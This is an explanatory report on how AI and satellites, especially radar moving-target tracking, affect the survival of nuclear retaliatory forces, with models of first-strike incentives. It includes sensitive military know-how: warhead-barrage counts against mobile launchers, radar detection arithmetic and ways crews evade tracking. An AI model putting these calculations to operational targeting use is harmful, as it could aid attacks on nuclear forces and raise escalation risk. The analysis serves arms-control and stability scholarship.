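# Artificial intelligence in military space systems and the security of nuclear second-strike forces

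## How nuclear retaliation depends on satellites, and where AI enters

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Deterrence between nuclear-armed states rests largely on this ability. Leaders have little to fear from attacking if they expect to destroy all of a rival's weapons, but if they expect thirty or forty warheads in return, they have to weigh the loss of as many cities. Satellites matter to both attack and retaliation. They photograph missile bases, detect the heat of rocket launches and relay orders to nuclear forces, and the United States now plans to shoot down missiles from orbit. Artificial intelligence (AI), here mostly software that learns from examples to do a task such as recognising a vehicle in a picture, could be used for all four purposes.

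### Why retaliation deters

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued against the belief, held by many Western commentators in the late 1950s, that war had become nearly impossible once both sides had the bomb. Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. The claim assumed that the ten bombs would arrive. Even with the aircraft at ten separate points, in extremely strong shelters, Wohlstetter put the chances of one surviving the attack at about one in a million. A 1959 commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, concluded that a country cannot base deterrence on the weapons it has, only "on what we would have left" after an attack.

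Wohlstetter identified six hurdles to retaliation. A force has to run safely and affordably in peacetime, without false alarms or accidents. It has to survive the attack. Leaders have to decide to retaliate and communicate that decision to the crews. The weapons then have to reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker can defeat the force by causing enough failures at any one hurdle. Satellites affect survival, the decision and its transmission, penetration, and, through false alarms, safety in peacetime.

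### How each kind of force survives

A silo protects its missile in an underground tube beneath a heavy lid, so an attacker has to land a warhead very close to destroy it. Satellites can photograph silos during construction, so their positions are already known and better image recognition adds little to the threat. Warning satellites matter to silos because they can detect an incoming attack in time for a state to fire its missiles before the warheads land, a practice called launch on warning.

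Mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles, have little armour and rely on movement to survive. Once they leave their garrison, they can hide in forests or tunnels, and a picture of a launcher's position is out of date once it drives off. Wohlstetter argued that scattering weapons over the roads loosens central control and raises the risk of accidents. Missile submarines on patrol rely on concealment in a vast stretch of ocean, but their crews still have to receive the order to fire.

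Bombers on an airfield are large, easy to damage and easy to count, so they depend on alert crews who can take off within minutes of a warning. They are often less ready than people think. In the 1950s the public widely believed that a third of the American bomber force was always airborne and ready for combat, but Wohlstetter calculated from congressional testimony that the aircraft spent about four per cent of their time in the air. Parked bombers remain exposed. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked airbases deep inside Russia with more than 100 drones that it had smuggled into the country over several months. According to the research institute SIPRI (2026), the attack reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, gives a lower estimate of 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers disabled,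 and adds that Ukraine had used AI to train the drones.

None of these protections is enough alone, as Wohlstetter insisted, which is why it makes sense to combine them. An attacker who can find missile trucks still has to destroy silos and hunt down submarines within the same hour.

### What makes a crisis stable

Thirty years later, *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, by the RAND analysts Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), gave the problem its standard form. It defined first-strike stability as a condition in which, during a crisis, neither superpower believes that the other has a motive to attack first, so neither feels pressed by the other's forces to fire first. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, a longer account of the method, also defined stability by what each side perceives.

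Kent and colleagues compared the damage each side would suffer if it struck first and took the retaliation with the damage it risked if it waited and the enemy struck first. When the two are similar, striking first gains little and a crisis can ease. When waiting looks far worse, each side has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too. Kent and colleagues judged the American and Soviet forces of 1988 reasonably stable. They also found that cutting the number of weapons alone did little for stability and could even harm it, because weapon types and basing mattered more than totals.

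The definition depends on what each side believes, including what it believes the other side thinks. Washington may know that it cannot find most of a rival's mobile missiles, but if the rival's leaders think it can, they still have a reason to fire early, and Washington has a reason to fear that they will. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* similarly argues that an aggressor has a greater incentive to strike if it merely suspects that the defender cannot retaliate. A war can therefore start because a force is vulnerable or because leaders fear that it is.

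### Four links between satellites and retaliation

Raju and Wan (2024), in *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus*, describe how China, Russia and the United States have all built satellites into their nuclear deterrence for missile warning, command and communications, surveillance and navigation. The three countries depend on satellites to different degrees, so losing one type may matter much more to one country than to another.

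Counterforce, an attack on an opponent's military forces and above all its nuclear ones, begins with locating them. Camera satellites need daylight and clear skies. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and some can also detect moving vehicles. AI has three uses in this search. Image-recognition software, trained on labelled pictures, picks out the few images among many thousands that may show a launcher. Sensor fusion combines radar, photographs and intercepted radio signals into one estimate of what is where. Satellite tasking works out which satellite should look at which place next, so that a vehicle seen on one pass is still in view on the next. An attacker needs all of this to keep custody of a target, meaning an unbroken track of it once it has been identified. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) observed that the survival of mobile missiles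 and submarines depends largely on how hard it is to find and track them long enough for a weapon to arrive. They thought machine learning could in principle ease the search, but warned that a disarming strike makes severe real-time demands. Software can shorten the time between taking a picture and recognising a launcher in it, but not the flight time of the missile aimed at that launcher.

*Intercepting missiles.* A missile that survives the first strike must still get past missile defenses. Satellites can track it in flight and send its path to interceptors on the ground, at sea or, in current American plans, in orbit. AI's task is battle management, which involves predicting trajectories, sorting warheads from decoys, and matching interceptors to targets within minutes. Software is well suited to predicting trajectories because they follow physical laws. Identifying decoys is harder because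 an enemy designs them to deceive and does not provide examples for training.

Early-warning satellites use infrared sensors to detect the heat of a rocket soon after launch, which gives bombers time to take off and leaders time to decide. Machine learning could help distinguish launches from other sources of heat, and decision-support software could summarize the reports for commanders. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train such software on simulated data because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. Operators may also trust the software's output too readily, a risk known as automation bias.

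Communications satellites are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links through which a state warns, orders and directs its nuclear forces. Many of these satellites also carry conventional military traffic. AI's main task here is to keep them working under attack. *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute, points out that a weapon closing on a satellite in low orbit may leave only minutes to respond, too few to wait for instructions from the ground. Onboard software could detect jamming or a suspicious approach and act at once, for instance by manoeuvring the satellite. However, the study also notes that the powerful processors advanced AI needs do not yet tolerate radiation well enough for reliable use in orbit, and that space offers few chances to train AI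 systems. The same ability could also be used offensively, since a satellite that can dodge by itself may be able to approach another by itself.

AI may weaken a rival's ability to retaliate by making its nuclear forces easier to find and its missiles easier to intercept. At the same time, it may protect a state's own ability to retaliate by improving warning and communications. Horowitz and colleagues expected some automation to make nuclear operations safer by delivering orders accurately and giving leaders more time.

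### A simple survival model

A short formula shows how the finding and intercepting links combine. Suppose a state has N missiles with one warhead each. Let pf be the chance that the attacker finds a given missile, pk the chance of destroying it once found, and pi the chance of intercepting it after launch. Then, on average,

warheads that get through = N × (1 − pf × pk) × (1 − pi)

Suppose a country has 100 missiles, the attacker destroys 80% of the missiles it finds (pk = 0.8), and its missile defence stops 30% of those launched in retaliation (pi = 0.3). These values are illustrative, and no public source gives real ones. If the attacker finds half of the missiles, it destroys 40. The other 60 are launched, the defence stops 18, and 42 get through. If the attacker finds 90, it destroys 72, and about 20 of the remaining 28 get through. Even if it finds all 100, 20 survive the attack and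 14 get through.

The same numbers can be used in Kent and colleagues' comparison of striking first with waiting. If damage is measured simply by the number of arriving warheads, a country that waits and is then hit by its rival's full force receives 70. If it strikes first, it receives 42 when pf is 0.5 and about 20 when pf is 0.9. By this crude measure, striking first reduces expected damage only if the country puts the chance of a rival first strike above 60 per cent in the first case and above 28 per cent in the second. These percentages should not be taken literally, because real leaders do not judge damage in proportion to the number of warheads, and even twenty would be a catastrophe for any country. The direction of the effect is sound enough, though. As a country gets better at finding its rival's weapons, attacking begins to look rational at a lower perceived risk of being struck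 first.

Interception is worse for stability than the formula suggests, since a real defence has a limited stock of interceptors. A defence that can stop 30 warheads would let 70 through from a full salvo of 100. It would halve the retaliation from the 60 missiles left after a first strike with pf at 0.5, and stop all 28 left with pf at 0.9. A defence too small to withstand a full attack may therefore be enough against a weakened retaliation, and a rival who sees one being built has to consider which of the two its owner is preparing for. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a nationwide missile defence, built by either superpower to compete with the other's missiles, generally erodes first-strike stability. They thought a smaller defence against accidental launches or third countries might do no harm, but that the first phase of the American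 plan at the time exceeded that level.

The formula leaves out warning and communications, although either can override its result. With timely warning, silo missiles can launch before pk applies to them. If the chain of command breaks, it fails for every missile at once, and the total falls to zero however many survive. The search for launchers can also succeed or fail for all of them at once, which the formula's averages do not show. If one recognition program searches for every launcher, a single new kind of camouflage may hide them all, and a single good training set may expose them all. This leaves the average unchanged but makes the attacker more likely to find nearly all the launchers or almost none.

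The defender knows N but has to guess pf, pk and pi from the attacker's satellite launches, budgets, press releases and wars. If pk is 0.8, and the defender's estimates range from 0.3 to 0.9 for finding and from 0.1 to 0.5 for interception, the number getting through ranges from 68 down to 14. A cautious planner builds a force on the assumption that only 14 will get through. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology early on, in "hype periods", and to underrate it later, in "trust gaps". During a hype period, an attacker may gamble on a higher pf than it has, and a defender may build more missiles, or put existing ones on a hair trigger, in response to a threat that does not yet exist.

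### Three kinds of escalation, and AI outside the nuclear forces

In a SIPRI paper published in June 2025, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer define nuclear escalation as a conventional conflict growing past some critical threshold until it ends in nuclear use. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee the result, usually because it has crossed a line its rival had drawn. It is accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act.

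One episode can contain more than one kind of escalation. If a state bombs air defences that happen to protect the other side's mobile missiles, it escalates inadvertently. The other side, fearing that it must use its missiles or lose them, may then fire them deliberately. The drone attack on Russian airfields raised a similar problem because, as Wan points out, Moscow had to judge whether Ukraine had meant to damage Russia's nuclear forces and whether Western states were involved. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but the government did not.

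The MIT Center for International Studies observes that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and Horowitz and colleagues knew of no case of accidental war, though they list cases of unintended escalation within crises and wars. This record is only limited reassurance, because few of those crises were between nuclear-armed states and none involved AI of the current kind.

The SIPRI paper identifies three places where AI might raise nuclear risk: nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), nuclear delivery vehicles, and military systems with no nuclear role. It focuses on the last, which governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions do not cover. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe two ways such systems could lead to nuclear use.

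AI can enter nuclear decisions through decision-support software, which may describe a situation, predict what comes next or recommend an action. Even a summary can sway a leader, since its selection of facts and phrasing can make an opponent look more threatening. The paper draws on a distinction between puzzles, which more data can solve, and mysteries, such as what a rival intends. Software is good at predicting a missile's impact point but poor at judging national resolve, on which deterrence depends heavily. Speed adds to the danger where forces stand ready to launch on warning, as in Russia and the United States. France has no such posture, and according to the paper, the Chinese and Indian practice of storing warheads apart from launchers helps prevent hasty use.

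AI may also weaken a second strike by helping conventional weapons and sensors with counterforce potential to find and hit mobile missiles, submarines or command posts. A state with these tools may grow bolder, and its adversary may adopt riskier postures or consider firing first in a crisis. These effects are inferred from mechanisms, and Horowitz says it is too early to assess the integration of AI into the nuclear domain empirically.

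### Large arsenals and small ones

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the key second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term despite advances in AI. A successful disarming strike would still need a great many weapons to destroy hardened and dispersed targets. They judge that large, diverse arsenals are likely to stay relatively secure, while smaller ones may become more vulnerable. They name India, North Korea and Pakistan as states with smaller and less varied forces.

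SIPRI's estimates for January 2026 show a wide spread in warhead numbers. The stockpile column includes deployed warheads, and the total adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
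| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | none or negligible | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none or negligible | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | none or negligible | 60 | 60 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of them belong to Russia and the United States, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026.

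The survival model supports Chernavskikh and Palayer's conclusion and gives a reason for it. If we assume for now that each missile's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none of 100 missiles gets through is below one in a billion, even when pf is 0.9. With ten missiles, it is about one in 230 when pf is 0.5 and about one in nine when pf is 0.9. The same improvement in finding missiles therefore leaves a large force able to retaliate devastatingly, but gives the enemy of a small force a real, if reckless, hope of escaping unharmed. China is harder to place because its 620 warheads are far more than ten but far fewer than the American or Russian stockpile. Chernavskikh and Palayer think its build-up is probably motivated partly by worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous.

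Other writers disagree about how long large forces will stay safe. In an interview recorded in November 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that AI cannot give any country total dominance while its rivals keep a secure second strike. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that a sufficiently large lead in AI could remove this check. Both sides accept that the outcome depends on whether retaliatory forces survive. They differ over how high pf and pi could climb and how fast, which for land-based forces depends largely on how well radar satellites can track missile-carrying trucks.

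## Radar satellites and the survival of mobile missiles

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, and an enemy trying to destroy them must track them for as long as it takes to decide and strike. Cameras in orbit cannot do this alone. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that a satellite camera can observe a place on land only about 30 per cent of the time, because it needs daylight and a mostly clear sky. In a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that all four were visible at once in 64 of 8,760 hours. Radar works at night and through cloud, so the survival of mobile missiles depends mostly on what radar satellites can do.

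### How radar detects movement from orbit

A radar sends out pulses and records their echoes. An object moving towards the radar returns its echo at a slightly higher frequency, and an object moving away returns it at a slightly lower one. This change is the Doppler shift:

shift = 2 × speed towards the radar ÷ wavelength

Ground moving-target indication (GMTI) uses frequency shifts in radar echoes to separate moving objects from the still ground and map them. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a truck driving straight at the radar at 40 km/h shifts the echo by about 740 hertz. The American JSTARS aircraft used GMTI over battlefields from 1991, but an aircraft cannot patrol over a rival's territory in peacetime, and air defences can shoot it down in war. A satellite can pass over that territory in peacetime and orbits above the reach of most air defences.

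It has a different one, which is its own speed of about 7,500 metres per second. Seen from a satellite, the ground itself is moving, and ground well ahead of the satellite returns echoes shifted by several hundred thousand hertz. Engineers could subtract this easily if all the ground in the radar's beam had the same shift. However, the beam has some width, so the ground at its leading edge approaches the satellite faster than the ground at its trailing edge. The echoes from still ground therefore cover a band of apparent speeds, which radar engineers call clutter. The width of the band is roughly

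spread of ground speeds = platform speed × wavelength ÷ antenna length

For a satellite radar with a ten-metre antenna and a 3-centimetre wavelength, the clutter (echoes from stationary ground) spans about 22 metres per second of apparent speed, or 80 km/h. With the same antenna on an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second, the span would be about 2 km/h, and a launcher moving at 40 km/h would stand out clearly. From orbit, the launcher's echo usually falls inside the clutter, because few trucks drive straight at the radar.

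Designers can recover some of these targets by putting several receivers along the antenna. The receivers pass the same point in space a fraction of a second apart, and stationary ground returns almost the same echo to each, so a computer can subtract one recording from another and keep what has changed. The subtraction is never perfect, and the remaining clutter sets a minimum detectable speed. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite, which Fetter and Sankaran cite, detected passenger cars at speeds as low as 8 km/h in a demonstration. That is slow enough to detect most launchers moving on a road. The method misses a launcher that has stopped or is crossing the beam at right angles, because it has no speed towards the radar.

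Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so a truck returns 256 times less power to a satellite 800 km away than to an aircraft 200 km away. A satellite therefore needs a large antenna, a powerful transmitter, or both. The area it can search for moving targets in a given time rises with the product of antenna area and transmitter power. Fetter and Sankaran put this product at 46 kilowatt-square metres for RADARSAT-2, 400 for the military radar satellites that the US Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007, and about 4 for the small commercial satellites of the Finnish company ICEYE.

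### Following a launcher that stops

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can find a parked vehicle. As the satellite flies, its radar records echoes from many points on the path, and a computer combines them into a picture of the ground, as if one very large antenna had collected them all. ICEYE's satellites, which weigh 85 kilograms each, can show details as small as 25 centimetres. Because the processing treats the scene as still, a moving truck comes out smeared and in the wrong place. If the satellite is 800 km away, a truck approaching it at 40 km/h appears more than a kilometre from its true position.

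An attacker needs both ground moving target indication (GMTI), which detects moving vehicles, and radar imaging, which can identify them. Suppose that GMTI detects a heavy vehicle leaving a missile garrison and a sharp image identifies it as a launcher. Later satellites follow it as one dot among others on a road. When the dot disappears, a satellite has to image the place where it was last moving, and an analyst or a program has to decide whether the vehicle parked there is the same one. The radar cannot do both jobs everywhere, because sharp images require the beam to stay on one small spot and the modes that cover large areas produce coarse pictures. AI is supposed to recognise launchers, direct the satellites and work out which new dot continues which old track.

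The software would have to be extremely accurate. If 100 launchers were hidden among 200,000 trucks, a program that recognised 99 per cent of the launchers and mistook one truck in a thousand for a launcher would flag 99 launchers and 200 trucks, so two in three alarms would be false. Tracking errors also build up. If a satellite passes every ten minutes and each handover from one pass to the next succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance of following a launcher continuously for a day is about 23 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, handovers could fail no more than about once in 1,370 times. Satellites can find a lost launcher again, so these figures do not rule out tracking, but an attacker needs nearly the whole force in view at the same moment.

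The defender will also try to fool the software with camouflage, decoys, jammers and radar-absorbing materials. Fetter and Sankaran think that disguising launchers as ordinary vehicles may work better than building fake launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose launcher looked from the outside like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Sharper pictures would not have helped to find it among hundreds of thousands of real lorries. Disguise has weaknesses, since a launcher needs guards and supplies, and an attacker that tracks it from a missile garrison can identify it whatever it looks like. But the defender can keep its best disguises out of peacetime exercises, so that the attacker's software never trains on them. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that the software would have time to adapt in the run-up to a nuclear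 war.

### Gaps, flight times and roads

If a launcher can drive at 40 km/h and no satellite observes it for 24 minutes, it can be anywhere within 16 km of its last known position, an area of about 800 square kilometres. After one minute, it can be at most about 670 metres away, and the area is about 1.4 square kilometres. The search area grows with the square of the time since the last observation.

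Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher's crew can know when the next gap in coverage will come. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, an unsigned application for research on tracking, builds its argument on this point. The crew can choose to drive only during gaps and hide under cover the rest of the time. Once the attacker loses track of a launcher, it stays lost for as long as it can hide, and each further move during a gap makes its location more uncertain. The attacker also has to track the whole force in all weather for days or weeks before a possible strike, because some launchers will be under cover whenever leaders decide to attack.

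The launcher can also move while the weapon is in flight. Fetter and Sankaran give flight times of 20 to 40 minutes for intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and hours for cruise missiles aimed at targets deep inside Russia or China. The table shows the circle's area in square kilometres when the warhead arrives, if the launcher keeps moving at 40 km/h.

| Time between last sighting and firing | No flight time | 20-minute flight | 30-minute flight | 40-minute flight |
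|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.4 | 620 | 1,340 | 2,350 |
| 24 minutes | 800 | 2,700 | 4,070 | 5,720 |

If a weapon takes 30 minutes to arrive, cutting the gap between satellite passes from 24 minutes to one shrinks the area where a mobile missile could be by only two-thirds, whereas with no flight time it would shrink that area almost to nothing. Beyond a certain point, more satellites add little unless the weapon also gets faster or can change course in flight.

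An attacker can make up for the uncertainty with a barrage, covering the whole area with nuclear explosions. If one warhead wrecks a launcher anywhere within 5 km, covering the 1,340 square kilometres in the table would take roughly 20 warheads for each launcher. Roads help the attacker, because a heavy launcher cannot drive everywhere. If it has to stay on a single road with no junctions, it can be anywhere along about 41 km of it, and five warheads are enough. Each junction adds more road to cover. Fetter and Sankaran's estimates are somewhat higher, at several warheads and up to a dozen for a launcher on one road, and at least several dozen for one that can use many roads or leave them. Against 100 launchers, even the lower figures come to 500 warheads on single roads and 2,000 in open country, compared with the 1,770 warheads the United States deploys.

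The survival model in the previous section assumed that an attacker destroys 80 per cent of the missiles it finds, which is far too high for a single warhead fired at a moving launcher. Under the same assumptions, one warhead has about a 24 per cent chance of destroying a launcher on a single road and about a 6 per cent chance in open country. An attacker that found all 100 launchers and fired one warhead at each would destroy about 24 or about 6 of them respectively. Launchers have this protection only if they move. A crew that parks in a known place and receives no warning will lose its launcher to the first warhead, so unless crews keep moving all the time, mobile missiles depend on early warning almost as much as silos do.

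Sending new target positions to missiles in flight would shrink the circle in which the launcher could be. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy could interfere with them or even divert the warhead. Ballistic warheads also cannot manoeuvre after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. If a missile with a 30-minute flight could receive updates until then, the launcher would still have 20 minutes to move, and the circle would cover about 560 square kilometres. Warheads that could steer towards a moving target near the end of their flight would shrink it much further. They would probably do more against mobile launchers than another hundred satellites, but the attacker would have to develop them and field them in large numbers.

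An attacker would find it easier to strike the launchers before they leave their garrisons, because this requires no tracking. Satellites only have to detect crews preparing to move, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that this could create the impression of a brief window for attack. A state that keeps most of its launchers in garrison in peacetime is vulnerable to such a strike, however well they can hide in the field.

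### Is concealment failing?

Lieber and Press (2017) made the best-known case that technology is undermining the two main ways states protect their nuclear forces, hardening and concealment. Accurate weapons can destroy hardened silos, they argued, and better remote sensing can find hidden forces. Because they could not tell how far counterforce technology would go, they advised states to keep several different kinds of retaliatory force as insurance. They were also sceptical of further arms cuts, because reducing the number of targets while sensors and accuracy improve makes a disarming strike easier.

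*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a book-length study from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, also described a growing ability among major powers to destroy mobile missiles. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds AI to the argument. It argues that launchers used to be protected by the volume of data, which analysts could not search in time, and that machine learning removes this protection. The argument holds when a satellite has already photographed a launcher but nobody has looked at the image. It applies only weakly to a launcher that looks like a lorry, and not at all to one in a tunnel.

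Thomas MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, is the most direct test of whether radar satellites threaten mobile missiles. MacDonald designed a set of satellite constellations and used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the same scenario many times with random variations, to estimate how often they would detect mobile launchers. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location changes over time, and calculated how many warheads it would take to cover the places where the launchers might be. He simulated the attack against one adversary with forces comparable to the attacker's and one with smaller forces. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. The defender already had some countermeasures and could add others cheaply. MacDonald concluded that neither current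 nor future radar satellites were likely to threaten mobile missiles enough to upset strategic stability.

MacDonald (2023) later put the point more strongly in a Stanford talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*. He said that scholars had assumed, without saying so, that states would operate their launchers badly. He argued that mobile missiles can survive today with simple changes to how crews move and hide.

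The Stanton Foundation proposal makes the same case in criticizing Lieber and Press for treating tracking as a matter of one sensor and one target, overestimating what radar could do, and paying too little attention to the gaps that a constellation of 21 satellites would leave. It adds that radar is the only sensor that works over wide areas at night and through cloud, so a defender who can defeat radar can defeat the whole system in those conditions. It lists jammers and simple physical decoys as likely ways to do this, but says their cost and availability needed more study.

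MacDonald's result depends on crews driving during gaps in satellite coverage and staying hidden between them for weeks, with nuclear weapons on board. A government has to trust them to do this. Wohlstetter's warning that scattered weapons are harder to control and more prone to accidents applies here too. A state that keeps its launchers in garrison for these reasons gets little of the protection shown in the simulation.

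Fetter and Sankaran are more guarded. They think a capable adversary should be able to defeat persistent tracking through camouflage, concealment and deception, but are unsure whether governments will trust these measures without also building more weapons. Their article appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on whether new technology threatens nuclear retaliation. In the issue's introduction, *The end of MAD?*, Glaser (2025) judged America's prospects of damage limitation "poor and declining". Damage limitation means destroying or intercepting enough of a rival's weapons to keep the harm from retaliation low. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither side can do this.

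These studies are less independent of each other than they look. Glaser and Fetter co-wrote an article on the same question in 2016, and the Stanton proposal already listed it among the optimists' works. But the flight-time calculation does not depend on anyone's views. To refute it, critics would have to show that missiles can receive updates in flight or that crews will fail to move.

### MacDonald's assumptions five years on

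Most of the large fall in launch prices came before MacDonald finished his thesis. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, which first carried a satellite in 2019. They think SpaceX's larger Starship rocket could lower it to $500. Launch was never the main expense for big radar satellites. Launching a ten-tonne satellite at Falcon Heavy prices costs $15 million, while each additional satellite in the 2007 Congressional Budget Office study cost about $1 billion.

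That study is a useful check on the thesis. Its most capable design had 21 satellites, which would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to develop and build and about as much again to run for 20 years. They could have observed fairly fast-moving targets 40 to 67 per cent of the time, under the most optimistic assumptions, and taken images sharp to one metre 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising the imaging figure to 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites. Including running costs, each of the 21 would have cost $3 billion to $4.5 billion, so MacDonald's figure of a few hundred billion dollars for 50 or more was in line with the prices of the time.

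Small satellites have only modestly reduced the cost of searching a given area. ICEYE's satellites cost $5 million to $10 million each, but each can search only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large designs could cover in the same time. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about 100 small ones and cost $500 million to $1 billion. An attacker would gain shorter gaps in coverage, because 100 satellites spread around the Earth pass overhead far more often than one. However, a short antenna makes slow vehicles harder to detect. By the formula given earlier, a three-metre antenna would have a clutter band about 270 km/h wide, so a cheap imaging satellite would not necessarily be suitable for GMTI.

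The number of satellites has changed most. The United States has launched several times as many reconnaissance satellites as MacDonald's minimum of 50, although only some carry radar. His cost estimate of a few hundred billion dollars is probably the most outdated, since mass production has lowered costs and the American government is already paying for constellations of this size.

AI has cut the time between taking an image and acting on it. If analysts need ten minutes to find and confirm a launcher, after a one-minute gap and before a 30-minute missile flight, the launcher could be anywhere in about 2,350 square kilometres when the warhead arrives. If software does the same work in one minute, the area falls to about 1,430 square kilometres, a reduction of almost 40 per cent. The effect is roughly the same as shortening the missile's flight by nine minutes. Better links between satellites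 also save time, because ground moving target indication (GMTI) produces enormous amounts of data that a satellite has to process on board or send down quickly.

The defender can also use AI. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce radio traffic for hundreds of fake transmitters, which would be hard to tell from a missile unit's real signals.

Shorter gaps between satellite passes make it especially hard to move launchers unseen. A crew that has 24 minutes between satellites can drive 16 km without being detected, but with one minute it can barely leave its hiding place. If the United States puts enough moving-target radars in orbit, the simple changes in routine that MacDonald recommended will stop working, and launchers will have to rely on jamming, disguise, decoys and tunnels. His thesis found these measures cheap and effective in simulation, which is weaker evidence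 than a test against a real constellation.

### What the United States has in orbit

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds America's spy satellites, began launching a large constellation into low orbit in May 2024. The fifteenth launch took place on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRO Launches NROL-136 Spy Satellites From Vandenberg* (2026), and the agency did not disclose how many satellites were on board. In April, the NRO (2026) said it had launched more than 200 satellites over the past few years, many of them for this constellation. Before a launch in May, the agency told reporters that the constellation includes cameras, radars and relay satellites that pass data to one another by laser, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches intelligence-gathering satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office* (2026). The NRO has not published the number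 of radar satellites or the slowest speed at which they can detect a moving target, although a rival would need both figures to judge the threat to its mobile missiles.

These satellites were also not designed mainly to follow vehicles. In August 2025 a Space Force general appeared to say that the service would soon launch satellites for ground tracking. Breaking Defense (2025) then reported in a correction that, according to the service, the satellites could "enable" ground tracking but had not been built for it. However, the NRO's deputy director, Major General Chris Povak, said that the constellation would provide the foundation for the ground-tracking system that his agency is developing with the Space Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*.

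The Space Force has also set up a squadron to use the data. Ayre (2026), in the official announcement *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron*, reports that the service activated it on 31 July 2026 at a temporary site on Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. Half of its members are intelligence analysts and half are satellite operators. The service plans to give it 45 posts in 2027 and 61 in 2028 if Congress approves the money. Colonel Nathaniel Peace, commander of Space Delta 7, which activated the squadron, described an "unblinking, persistent eye in space". Ayre, however, uses the future tense for the "hundreds" of satellites that are to supply the squadron. In September, Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* described the squadron as the Space Force's first operational unit dedicated to tracking moving targets from space.

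A separate set of satellites will track aircraft, drones and cruise missiles, a task known as airborne moving-target indication (AMTI). An aircraft flying towards the radar at 900 km/h is easier to detect than a truck in one respect, because its speed puts it far outside the clutter band that hides the truck. But it covers 15 km in a minute, so even short gaps in coverage matter, and a small cruise missile returns a weak echo. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, told reporters that it launched the first AMTI satellites in September 2026, according to Defense Daily's *SB-AMTI Gets $6 Billion Less in Senate Bill Than Envisioned by DAF*. The Vanguard USA's *Space Force's first SB-AMTI launch* (2026) reports that they are prototypes and will not provide global coverage. Their main purpose is to produce data for improving the processing, battle management and targeting software.

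### What the United States plans

The American military has wanted to track vehicles from space for decades. A joint project called Discoverer II aimed to do this in the late 1990s, and Congress later cancelled another radar programme over its cost. Northrop Grumman is now building the ground-tracking system, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Pins Hopes on Space-Based Radar Systems*. General Michael Guetlein, then second in command of the Space Force, expected the first capability as early as 2027, Everstine reported in *U.S. Space Force, NRO To Field Space-Based GMTI In 2027*. The military has not announced the size of the constellation. Povak said it would depend on how often the satellites need to revisit their targets, according to Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Evolution Of U.S. Satellite Proliferation, NRO Official Says*. Following a convoy for an air strike and following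 a nuclear force for a disarming strike would therefore require very different numbers of satellites. By the arithmetic above, shortening a gap from 24 minutes to one takes roughly 24 times as many satellites of the same kind.

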